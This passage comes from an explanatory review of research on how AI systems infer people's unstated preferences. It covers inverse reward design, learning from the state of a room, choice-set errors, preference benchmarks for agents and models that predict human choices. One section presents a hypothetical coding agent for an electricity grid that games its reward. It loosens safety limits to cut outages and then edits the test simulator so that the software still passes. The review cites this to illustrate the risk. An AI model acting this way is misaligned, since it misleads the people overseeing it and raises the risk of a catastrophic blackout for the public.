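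*Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function Alice could have written. Without it, a reward function that gave 100 points to every route would look very likely, though it explains nothing about her choice. Calculating *Z* exactly would mean planning a route for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the robot treats its training behaviour as *b* demonstrations by Alice and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

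To put invented numbers on the lava case, suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that crossing it costs 10, and starts with 50% on each. Training contained no lava, so both possibilities give every training route the same score, and both stay at 50% after the robot reads Alice's reward function. The robot then comes to a shortcut through lava that would save it 2 points. The expected value of taking it is:

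0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = −3

Going round is worth 0, so the robot goes round. If it had taken Alice's reward function literally, it would have expected to gain 2.

If the training environment had included this shortcut, the same omission would be evidence that lava is harmless. Suppose Alice could have written either a function that ignores lava or one that makes the robot go round it. With *b* = 1, her choice to ignore lava would raise the probability that lava is harmless from 50% to more than 99.9%.

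Maximising expected reward doesn't always make a robot cautious. If 10 points were also a possible value for lava, and each of the three possible values had a probability of one third, the average would be zero and the robot would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. Because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, this rule needs something to compare each route with. One option is the robot's starting position, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure.

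"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, and it reliably avoided lava even though its designer, Alice, had never mentioned it. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one matching the target and the other matching grass. A robot that followed the proxy reward literally could head for the lava, whereas a robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified.

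The most realistic version had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements for each square. When Alice's reward function was a weighted sum of those measurements, the results were nearly as good as in the easiest version. When the robot had to first classify each square as grass, dirt or target, every method did much worse, partly because the robot could mistake lava for the target.

These experiments show that the idea works when its assumptions hold. The designer was simulated and her errors were independent, but a real designer might make the same mistake in every version of an instruction. The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be an important part of the solution.

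### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the robot can ask Alice about the lava before it moves, but loses 0.5 points for interrupting her. If she says the lava is harmless, the robot takes the shortcut and gains 2 points. If she says it is harmful, the robot goes round and gains nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the robot thinks the lava is to be harmful.

| Chance that lava costs 10 | Take the shortcut | Go round | Ask first |
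|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **1.8** | 0 | 1.46 |
| 50% | −3 | 0 | **0.5** |
| 90% | −7 | **0** | −0.3 |

If the chance of harm is 50%, asking is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is better than going round. At 2%, the answer would almost certainly be that lava is harmless, so asking loses more than it is likely to save. With these numbers, asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 6% and 75%.

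The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If lava took away 1,000 points instead of 10, asking would be worthwhile once the chance of harm passed about 1 in 2,000. A robot following the worst-case rule would handle that case well, but in the original example it would also go round when the chance of harm was 2%, giving up 1.8 points each time.

The calculation assumes that Alice knows the answer and that the robot knows what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose the question. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right flight from a list, a $7 nonstop, and then she thinks her work is done. But she got that result without penalising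 overnight flights, so she never added the penalty, and the assistant buys an overnight flight the next time.

Ordinary inverse reward design can't fix this, because it infers only which flight on the training list Alice thinks is best. Mindermann and colleagues' program has her compare options that are not the best. It shows her two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

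The program chooses the question with the highest expected gain in information:

information gained = uncertainty about her answer − the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew her true reward function

The subtraction removes questions whose answers would be mostly noise. If Alice has no settled view about something, her answer will be hard to predict but will reveal little about what she wants.

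Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight shopping and on moving around a grid. Asking as few as five randomly chosen questions, each with a few options, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the questions actively helped further. But even a very informative question may not be worth asking if the answer won't affect what the robot does, such as a question about lava for a robot that will only ever mow a lawn.

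A more serious gap, which Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the program can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Alice judges reward functions by the behaviour they produce in training, and if there is no lava there, functions that differ only in whether they penalise lava produce the same behaviour. To learn lava's weight, the program would first have to identify lava as a possible feature and then add it to a new training environment.

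### What an unbroken vase reveals

When nobody is available to answer, the surroundings may contain evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues, who described the robot that might break a vase on its way to the purple door, note that people have usually lived in a place for some time before a robot arrives and have already arranged it to suit themselves. A fragile vase still standing in a busy room suggests that someone has been walking around it.

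Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 5% chance of breaking it each day, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. The vase would then have about a 5% chance of surviving 60 days with the careless person and a 94% chance with the careful one. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that the person cared, and found the vase intact after 60 days, would now be about 95% confident of it.

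Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to whole environments. The robot sees only the present state, *s*, and assumes that Alice has been acting for *T* steps. For any candidate reward function, it uses the noisy choice rule to work out how she would probably have behaved. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state it sees:

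P(*s* | reward function) = Σ P(history | reward function)

The algorithm adjusts the reward function step by step to make this probability as high as possible, with a prior that discourages extreme weights. Finally, it combines the result with the instruction:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts, and Shah and colleagues tuned it for each method they compared. One alternative penalises any change to the features of the environment. Another, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

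| Test | Instruction alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Learning from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction covers it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
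| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train test shows why penalizing change is a poor substitute for knowing what people want. The train's position changes constantly, so the robot with that penalty immediately broke the train to keep it still. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had been picking them, and picked more. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing one nearly as well. This error did no harm in the test, but it might in a house where someone was saving batteries for a storm.

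The method failed when the vase stood where Alice would never have walked. The robot had her starting position, and no sensible route from there to her goal passed the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. The equivalent in the invented example is to give both people a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase each day, which leaves the observer's estimate at 50%. The robot therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through the vase on the way to its own goal.

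Surprisingly, the robot did better with less information about the starting point. When it treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the histories it considered took Alice past the vase, so the robot learned not to break it. This result is encouraging, but the robot was right partly by luck. It gave weight to histories that had not happened, and the same uncertainty could make it protect a pile of rubbish that Alice had never reached.

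What the robot learns also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has taken only one or two steps, it learns very little. If it assumes too many, it still learns what not to break, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

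All of these tests used small grids, and the robot had an exact model of how the world worked and a list of the features that might matter. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should take on tasks it has inferred, since it might do those instead of the one Alice gave it. The robot's inferences seem safest when it uses them to decide when to be careful or what to ask her.

### Wrong assumptions about people's options

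Inverse reward design and learning from the state of the world both compare what a person did with what they could have done. In inverse reward design, the alternatives are the other reward functions Alice could have written, and in the vase example, they are the other states she could have left the room in. A robot that is wrong about these alternatives can draw false conclusions even if it is right about everything else.

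Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf, but she didn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the general formula, the error is in the denominator, which covers every option in the set *C* that the robot thinks she had:

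P(choice | reward, *C*) = exp(*b* × value of the choice) / Σ exp(*b* × value of each option in *C*)

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the robot assumed were available. They measured regret, defined here as how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

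| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The mistake did little harm on average when the person could choose the best route. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order. The losses and gains then cancel out, because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

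The last row is far worse because the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. For example, a person might have only two routes, both of which cross lava, and pick the one that crosses slightly less. If the robot's model omits her other route and includes several that avoid lava, her choice looks like the worst one, and the robot infers that she wanted to cross lava. Such cases were rare, and the median regret was zero in every row, but the largest single loss in the last row was 24.7 points.

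Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people had many options. The worst case is then less likely, because the robot will overlook fewer of the poor alternatives that a person rejected. But assuming too many options is also the mistake in the peanut example. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had considered others too, and the regret was 0.67. The advice is therefore sensible only as a way to limit the damage. When the stakes are high, the robot would do better to check whether the person knew about an option, such as the cheaper packet in the peanut example.

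A missing feature causes a different problem. In the lava example, the robot's hypotheses could include a reward of −10 for lava only because the robot could represent lava. If a robot's features can't distinguish lava from the target, or a broken vase from an intact one, none of its candidate reward functions will match what the person wants. Bayesian inference can't fix this, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

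The evidence can also be missing because nobody produced it. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so a robot that infers what people want from the results of their effort would miss this preference. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, note that the problem hardly matters for a household robot but could matter for more capable systems. This unspecified preference leaves no trace in anyone's behaviour, but de Font-Reaulx's formula would easily predict it from the fact that people want to live.

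### How much a safe instruction would have to contain

Alice might try to solve the problem by writing a better reward function. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this would take an impractical amount of information for a sufficiently capable machine. Their analysis concerns reward functions that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and that stay fixed once the machine starts work.

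They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, and then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but could never list every possible trick in advance.

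An agent that acted at random would do the grid little harm, because it could hardly produce a code change that anyone would accept. A highly capable agent that pursued an arbitrary goal could do enormous harm. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold *t* between these two cases. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a safe reward function must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

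bits needed ≥ (1 / *a*) × [*t* log₂(*t* / *u*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*) / (1 − *u*))]

Here *u* is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half a standard deviation. The number *a* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When *a* is small, most safe outcomes will be impossible, so the reward function has to identify a great many of them.

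The bound depends on numbers nobody has measured. If *t* is 0.5, *u* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a large company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far more, suggesting that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket in the formula to reach terabytes, though, *u* would have to be extremely close to zero.

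The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but they still assume the groups are independent of one another. If de Font-Reaulx is right that many values follow from a few others, this assumption is badly wrong for people. Knowing that a designer doesn't want anyone to die rules out an enormous number of very different outcomes. The theorem is better read as a strong argument against relying on a list of good and bad outcomes than as evidence that no compact model of values could be safe.

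They also prove that an agent with even a little information can do better than one that acts blindly, as long as it doesn't optimise too hard. They suggest that designers keep updating the reward function by giving feedback, answering the agent's questions and letting it learn from its surroundings. Inverse reward design alone would not be enough, because a robot that corrects its instruction once and then maximises the result still has a fixed goal.

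### How current agents handle missing preferences

Language-model agents rarely calculate a posterior over reward functions, but they face the same choice between inferring, acting and asking. *iPrefBench*, which researchers at Ohio State University and Apple released in October 2026, gives agents 130 incomplete requests from a fictional phone user called Jordan Avery. Each agent receives a log of 3,051 past events from 26 apps and can question a language model that plays Jordan.

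If Jordan asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, the log shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests. An agent succeeds only if it completes every step and gets every detail right. The table also shows how often the agent asked about a detail when it needed to, and how many of its requests for information were necessary.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Details correct, available in the log | Details correct, known only to Jordan | Necessary questions asked | Requests that were necessary |
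|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

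The agents were good at operating the phone. Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, but often with the wrong details. Sometimes an agent noticed a missing detail and guessed. In other cases it never noticed, as when an agent booking a round trip accepted the dates the app had already filled in. Agents asked more than twice as often when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, which suggests they respond better to a visible obstacle than to a gap in the request.

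Telling the agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting helped a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked about 85.0% of the details it needed to ask about, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But it also sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, or about eight extra messages for each additional success, and only 42.5% of its requests were necessary. Whether the extra messages are worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are. Eight interruptions may be reasonable to prevent a payment to the wrong person but too many to prevent a wrong table size. The scoring treats all errors alike, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

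Access to the user's past behaviour helped Qwen 3.8-27B get details right, but the model asked fewer of the necessary questions. It got 35% of the details in the log right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full log brought no further improvement. The share of necessary questions it asked fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log. The extra information seems to have made the agent less likely to ask without making it better at recognising what it didn't know.

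Two other benchmarks suggest that agents are still weak at inferring preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which change over time. Agents had to order deliveries, use local services and arrange travel after seeing scattered conversations and records of past behaviour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, and only 33.7% of tasks were completed in all four attempts. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user.

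Scores were much lower on tasks where the agent had to notice that something was missing and find it. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks and 46.0% on the others, and DeepSeek models averaged 27.8% and 44.1%. Giving the agents the users' true preferences raised the averages to only 51.2% for Claude and 52.7% for DeepSeek. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in applying a preference once it is known.

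Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, found a much larger gap between being told a preference and having to infer it. Their 480 tasks involve an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. For example, a user might ask for the travel time between two places, and the agent has to work out from earlier sessions that the user cycles. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 7.71% of the time with no history, 15.62% with the history and 82.92% when told the relevant preference. With the history, it succeeded only 8.33% of the time when a task depended on two preferences.

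Part of the gap comes from the system that Shin and colleagues built to read the history. It retrieves two past sessions by matching the request to screenshots, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, then summarises the preference they reveal. Retrieval found a relevant session 71.88% of the time, but the agents acted in line with the right preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. Two people who looked through a sample of the raw sessions identified the preference 85.83% of the time, so the sessions contained most of the necessary information. A better system would probably close much of the gap, although Gemini 3 Pro still failed more than half the time when its behaviour matched the preference.

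All three benchmarks use invented users with preferences written in advance, so their scores don't cover preferences that a real person has never considered.

Agents must also decide which of a person's known preferences applies. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested three models on 47 planning tasks in which a user's preferences from different contexts conflict, such as a work deadline and a family plan. GPT-4o did about equally well with the preferences sorted by context (0.793 out of 1) and in a single list (0.788), as long as it had instructions on which context took priority. Removing those instructions from the sorted version lowered scores by as much as 0.209 across the three models. The models were old by late 2026, and the two AI judges agreed only modestly on individual constraints. Still, the result suggests that asking a person what matters most today may help more than a better-organised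 record of their preferences.

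## Using a language model to predict people's choices

When an assistant has no record of its user and cannot ask, it can still guess their preferences from what people tend to want. Language models are convenient for this because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers ask a model to choose as a person would, and others first train it further on records of real choices.

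### What writing reveals about preferences

Few people have written that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but many have written about being stung or about checking their shoes in the desert. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that novels, obituaries and online threads about career regret are full of implicit judgements about which lives sound appealing and which trade-offs seem fair. To predict such text, a language model probably has to learn some of these judgements.

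They add that writing may sometimes be better evidence than behaviour. Someone who thinks life is priceless may still forget to wear a seat belt, and an observer who saw only the behaviour would underestimate how much they want to live. But writers choose what to mention. An obituary is more likely to praise someone's devotion to their family than their wish for a higher salary.

Sceptics think that language models only reproduce patterns in text, so a model asked to choose between two lives would pick the one with the more cheerful description. Easy cases can't show whether they are right, because any model that handles language well will favour winning the lottery over being assaulted. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore propose a harder test of whether a model trades income against years of life at the same rate as people do.

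A model can also use similarity to carry a judgement over to something new. A simple version of the calculation is:

predicted score = Σ (similarity × score of known item) / Σ similarity

As an invented example, suppose someone scores a wasp in the bedroom at −60, a snake at −80 and a toy lobster at 10. A machine that rates a scorpion as very similar to a wasp (0.8) and a snake (0.7) but not to a toy lobster (0.1) will predict a score of about −64 for the scorpion. If its similarity ratings were based on shape alone, at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, it would predict about −9.

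Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied this effect in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). Their programs chose between actions and received rewards based on how morally acceptable each action was. Programs learned better when their similarity judgements were closer to people's. Language models learn which things are similar largely from how people write, so their similarity judgements should reflect what things mean to people as well as what they look like.

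Similarity is a poor guide when a small difference matters a lot. A peanut biscuit is very similar to an almond biscuit, but the difference matters to someone with a peanut allergy. A model may also judge similarity by the wrong feature, which the Deep Value Benchmark tests for.

### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on which of two complete lives people would rather have, a preference few people have had reason to express. They wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long. They published a sample story, which they did not use in the study, about Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

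The researchers varied each story at random. The main character died at any age from 60 to 90, and household income ranged from a third below to a third above what was typical for the job. They added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories. They then paired the stories and asked people which life they would prefer for themselves. After exclusions and weighting to match the adult population of the United States, the dataset had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

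The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. It answered either immediately, with a single letter, or after some reasoning. They collected its answers before publishing any results from people, so it could not have copied those results.

Each story was about equally likely to win, so the study's correlations convert easily into rates of agreement. The table shows how often each predictor would match one person's choice.

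| Predictor | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Another person who saw the same pair | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of which life most people prefer | 71% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is an achievement for a preference so remote from everyday life, but another person's choice is a modest standard. Suppose that 80% of people prefer tea to coffee and nobody makes a mistake. Always guessing tea will be right 80% of the time, while copying a random person's answer will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because that person is sometimes in the minority. A model can therefore do better than a random person's choice just by predicting the most popular answer.

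People also answer inconsistently, which makes any one of them a worse guide. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow a stable preference most of the time and choose at random otherwise. If *n* is the share of random answers, then:

correlation between a person's two answers = (1 − *n*)²

The correlation was 0.49, so *n* is about 30%. For GPT-5.4, *n* was 9% when it answered immediately and 6% after reasoning. After removing this noise, the researchers estimated that, on average, 80% of people preferred one life in a pair and 20% the other. They also estimated that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference 86% of the time when it answered immediately and 92% after reasoning. Both accuracy estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so they are compatible with perfect knowledge of the majority's preference and with much weaker knowledge.

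Researchers often use the rate at which people repeat their own answers, called the self-consistency ceiling, as the upper limit on a predictor's accuracy. Here that rate is 74%, but the study's own assumptions imply a higher limit. A predictor that knew each person's real preference would be right whenever they followed it and half the time when they chose at random, or about 85% of the time overall. People match their own earlier answers less often than that because either answer could have been random. The higher limit applies only if people have stable preferences. If some of them made up their minds on the spot and felt differently four weeks later, some of the apparent noise came from preferences that had not yet formed.

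The gap between 71% and 85% is what a predictor could gain by knowing about the individual. Simple facts about people changed GPT-5.4's answers but did not reliably improve them. The researchers told it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added eight answers about attitudes to subjects such as risk, money and long life. With all of this, the correlation between its immediate answers and people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36, but the correlation after reasoning fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Other researchers have given models far more data about each person.

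### How much a longer life is worth

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how strongly income, longevity and hardship at work influenced each choice. These raw effects are hard to compare because random answers make every effect look smaller, so the researchers divided the effects of longevity and hardship by the effect of income. This gives the value of longevity and hardship in terms of income. The study reports each value as a ratio to the value for people, not as a sum of money, so the figure for people is always 1.

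| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of income on choices | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Effect of longevity on choices | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Effect of hardship at work on choices | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Worth of longevity, in income | 1 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Worth of avoiding hardship at work, in income | 1 | 0.68 | 1.75 |

In a made-up example, if people would give up 10% of their income for a certain number of extra years, GPT-5.4's immediate choices would imply giving up about 14%, and its choices after reasoning would imply about 23%. Only the second difference from people's figure is large enough to rule out chance. For hardship, the value implied by the immediate choices is about a third lower than people's, and the value implied by the choices after reasoning is three-quarters higher, but both differences could be due to chance.

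GPT-5.4 was better at predicting how people valued the rest of the stories' content, such as family, friendships and career. The researchers estimated the worth of each of the 28 stories apart from the details they had varied. GPT-5.4's immediate answers accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations, compared with 58% for its reasoned answers.

Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices but apparently worse at estimating what people value. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, while weighing income against lifespan depends more on intuition. As in Shah and colleagues' mazes, better predictions did not guarantee more accurate estimates of values.

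The choice of model matters even more. The estimated worth of longevity varied across the study's eight versions of OpenAI's models and settings, from 72% below people's figure for GPT-4o mini to 126% above it for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The older GPT-4o came closest, at 5% below, although it was worse than GPT-5.4 at predicting individual choices. Researchers needed the human data to know which estimate to trust.

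### The model's own leanings

GPT-5.4's choices may reflect its own leanings as well as what it has learned about people. The study asked it which life it would prefer as an adult American, and a model can draw on either to answer. Some of its leanings clearly aren't human. When it answered immediately, the order of the two stories affected its choice about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

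Like a systematic bias in a person, such a leaning doesn't average out. Suppose that 30% of people would choose a risky but exciting job, that the model itself always favours it, and that its own view makes up a fifth of its answer. However many answers the researchers average, its estimate will be about:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%

One likely source of such leanings is the training that turns a text-predicting model into a helpful assistant. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a finding that this training makes models behave less like people, across different model families and sizes. Abdel Haq and colleagues still used only models with this training, because others may not answer a two-way choice in a usable form. The training may explain why GPT-5.4 puts so much weight on a long life, if developers have trained it to be careful about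 health, but their study doesn't test this. A direct test would ask a model both what it recommends and what most people would choose, on questions where researchers already know people's answers. If its errors leaned towards its own recommendations, its values would be affecting its predictions.

### Rare preferences

A machine that serves many people also needs information about how their preferences vary. Asking GPT-5.4 the same question repeatedly is a poor way to get it. By the study's estimates, the model would give its usual immediate answer about 96 times out of 100, whereas people's actual choices split about 71 to 29. The model's answers vary because of random sampling, so their variation is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

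Researchers could instead ask a model to generate many different people and list what each one wants. Even if the model had exactly the right proportions, common preferences would appear first and rare ones late. The chance that a preference held by a share *p* of people is still missing after *k* generated people is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If 2% of people hold a preference and a language model generates people who hold it at the same rate, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 50 will hold it. The model must generate 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who does. If it produces the preference only 0.5% of the time, it must generate 598 people for the same chance.

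A developer who stops generating simulated people once their answers become repetitive will tend to miss the rarest preferences. Some of these, such as a religious objection to a common medicine, matter a great deal to the people who have them. If a model acts on behalf of the public, it seems safer to look for such cases deliberately, for example by asking which groups would object to a plan, than to rely on generating enough typical people.

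### Training a model on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the second approach and trained a language model on what people did in experiments. They gathered 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and transcribed every session into ordinary language. In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, while others test memory or learning.

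Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each participant's next response. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on one chip.

To score a model, they looked at the probability it gave to each choice that a person actually made:

score = average of −ln(probability of the actual choice)

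Lower scores are better. A model that gave each of two options a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Psychologists designed each of the specialised models in the table for a particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
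| New domain, logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Centaur also did well when the cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, when participants had three options rather than the two in similar training experiments, and on six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

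The results are impressive, though the comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. Psychologists normally fit a specialised model to each person and then predict that person's other choices. Binz and colleagues instead tested every model on people who were not in its training data, which suits a language model better.

Centaur's training data are also a limited guide to what people want from life. Most of the experiments study learning and decision-making in artificial tasks, and the participants are mainly from rich Western countries. The records generally leave out age, personality and income, so the model can learn about individuals only from what they do during a session.

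### Shortcuts from past choices

Centaur is given all of a participant's earlier choices in a session before it predicts the next one. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, a model can predict a tenth press without any information about what the button does. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. Centaur still beat specialised models when the researchers removed the task altogether, but it did worse than those models on some other tasks when the researchers removed the past choices.

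Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the instructions in the four experiments that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions in one version and replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J" in another. In both versions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

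The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the text still showed participants choosing other letters, and a good predictor would reasonably conclude that they weren't following the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a related point, that Centaur is predicting how a written account of an experiment continues, not taking part in the experiment. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks were too few to refute the wider research programme but enough "to shift the burden of proof".

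Oh and Gobet then ran a more detailed test on smaller models, which they had trained on the same data as Centaur. They kept the layout of the text and the past choices but replaced the details of what participants saw, and what happened after each choice, with generic words. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone were not enough for these models. The same is probably true of Centaur, since its training was so similar, but Oh and Gobet did not test it in the same way.

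In tests of 14 language models given extra training on recorded choices, all 14 predicted the choices of new participants better than the best model without that training. Even one with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model without the extra training. Training on recorded choices therefore seems to help most with the kinds of choice already on record, while larger models have a clear advantage on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar ones matter more for predicting preferences nobody has stated.

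### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating a whole series of choices, because each prediction is based on the person's real previous choices rather than the model's simulated ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the last choice will predict most of a participant's choices correctly, but when used to simulate the whole series, it will keep choosing the first option long after the swap.

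Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama, but adapted less well to the swap when it played alone, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a standard model of learning, not people, so this is only indirect evidence about human behaviour. But in a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur also made far more errors than people, and a specialised model beat it at both prediction and simulation.

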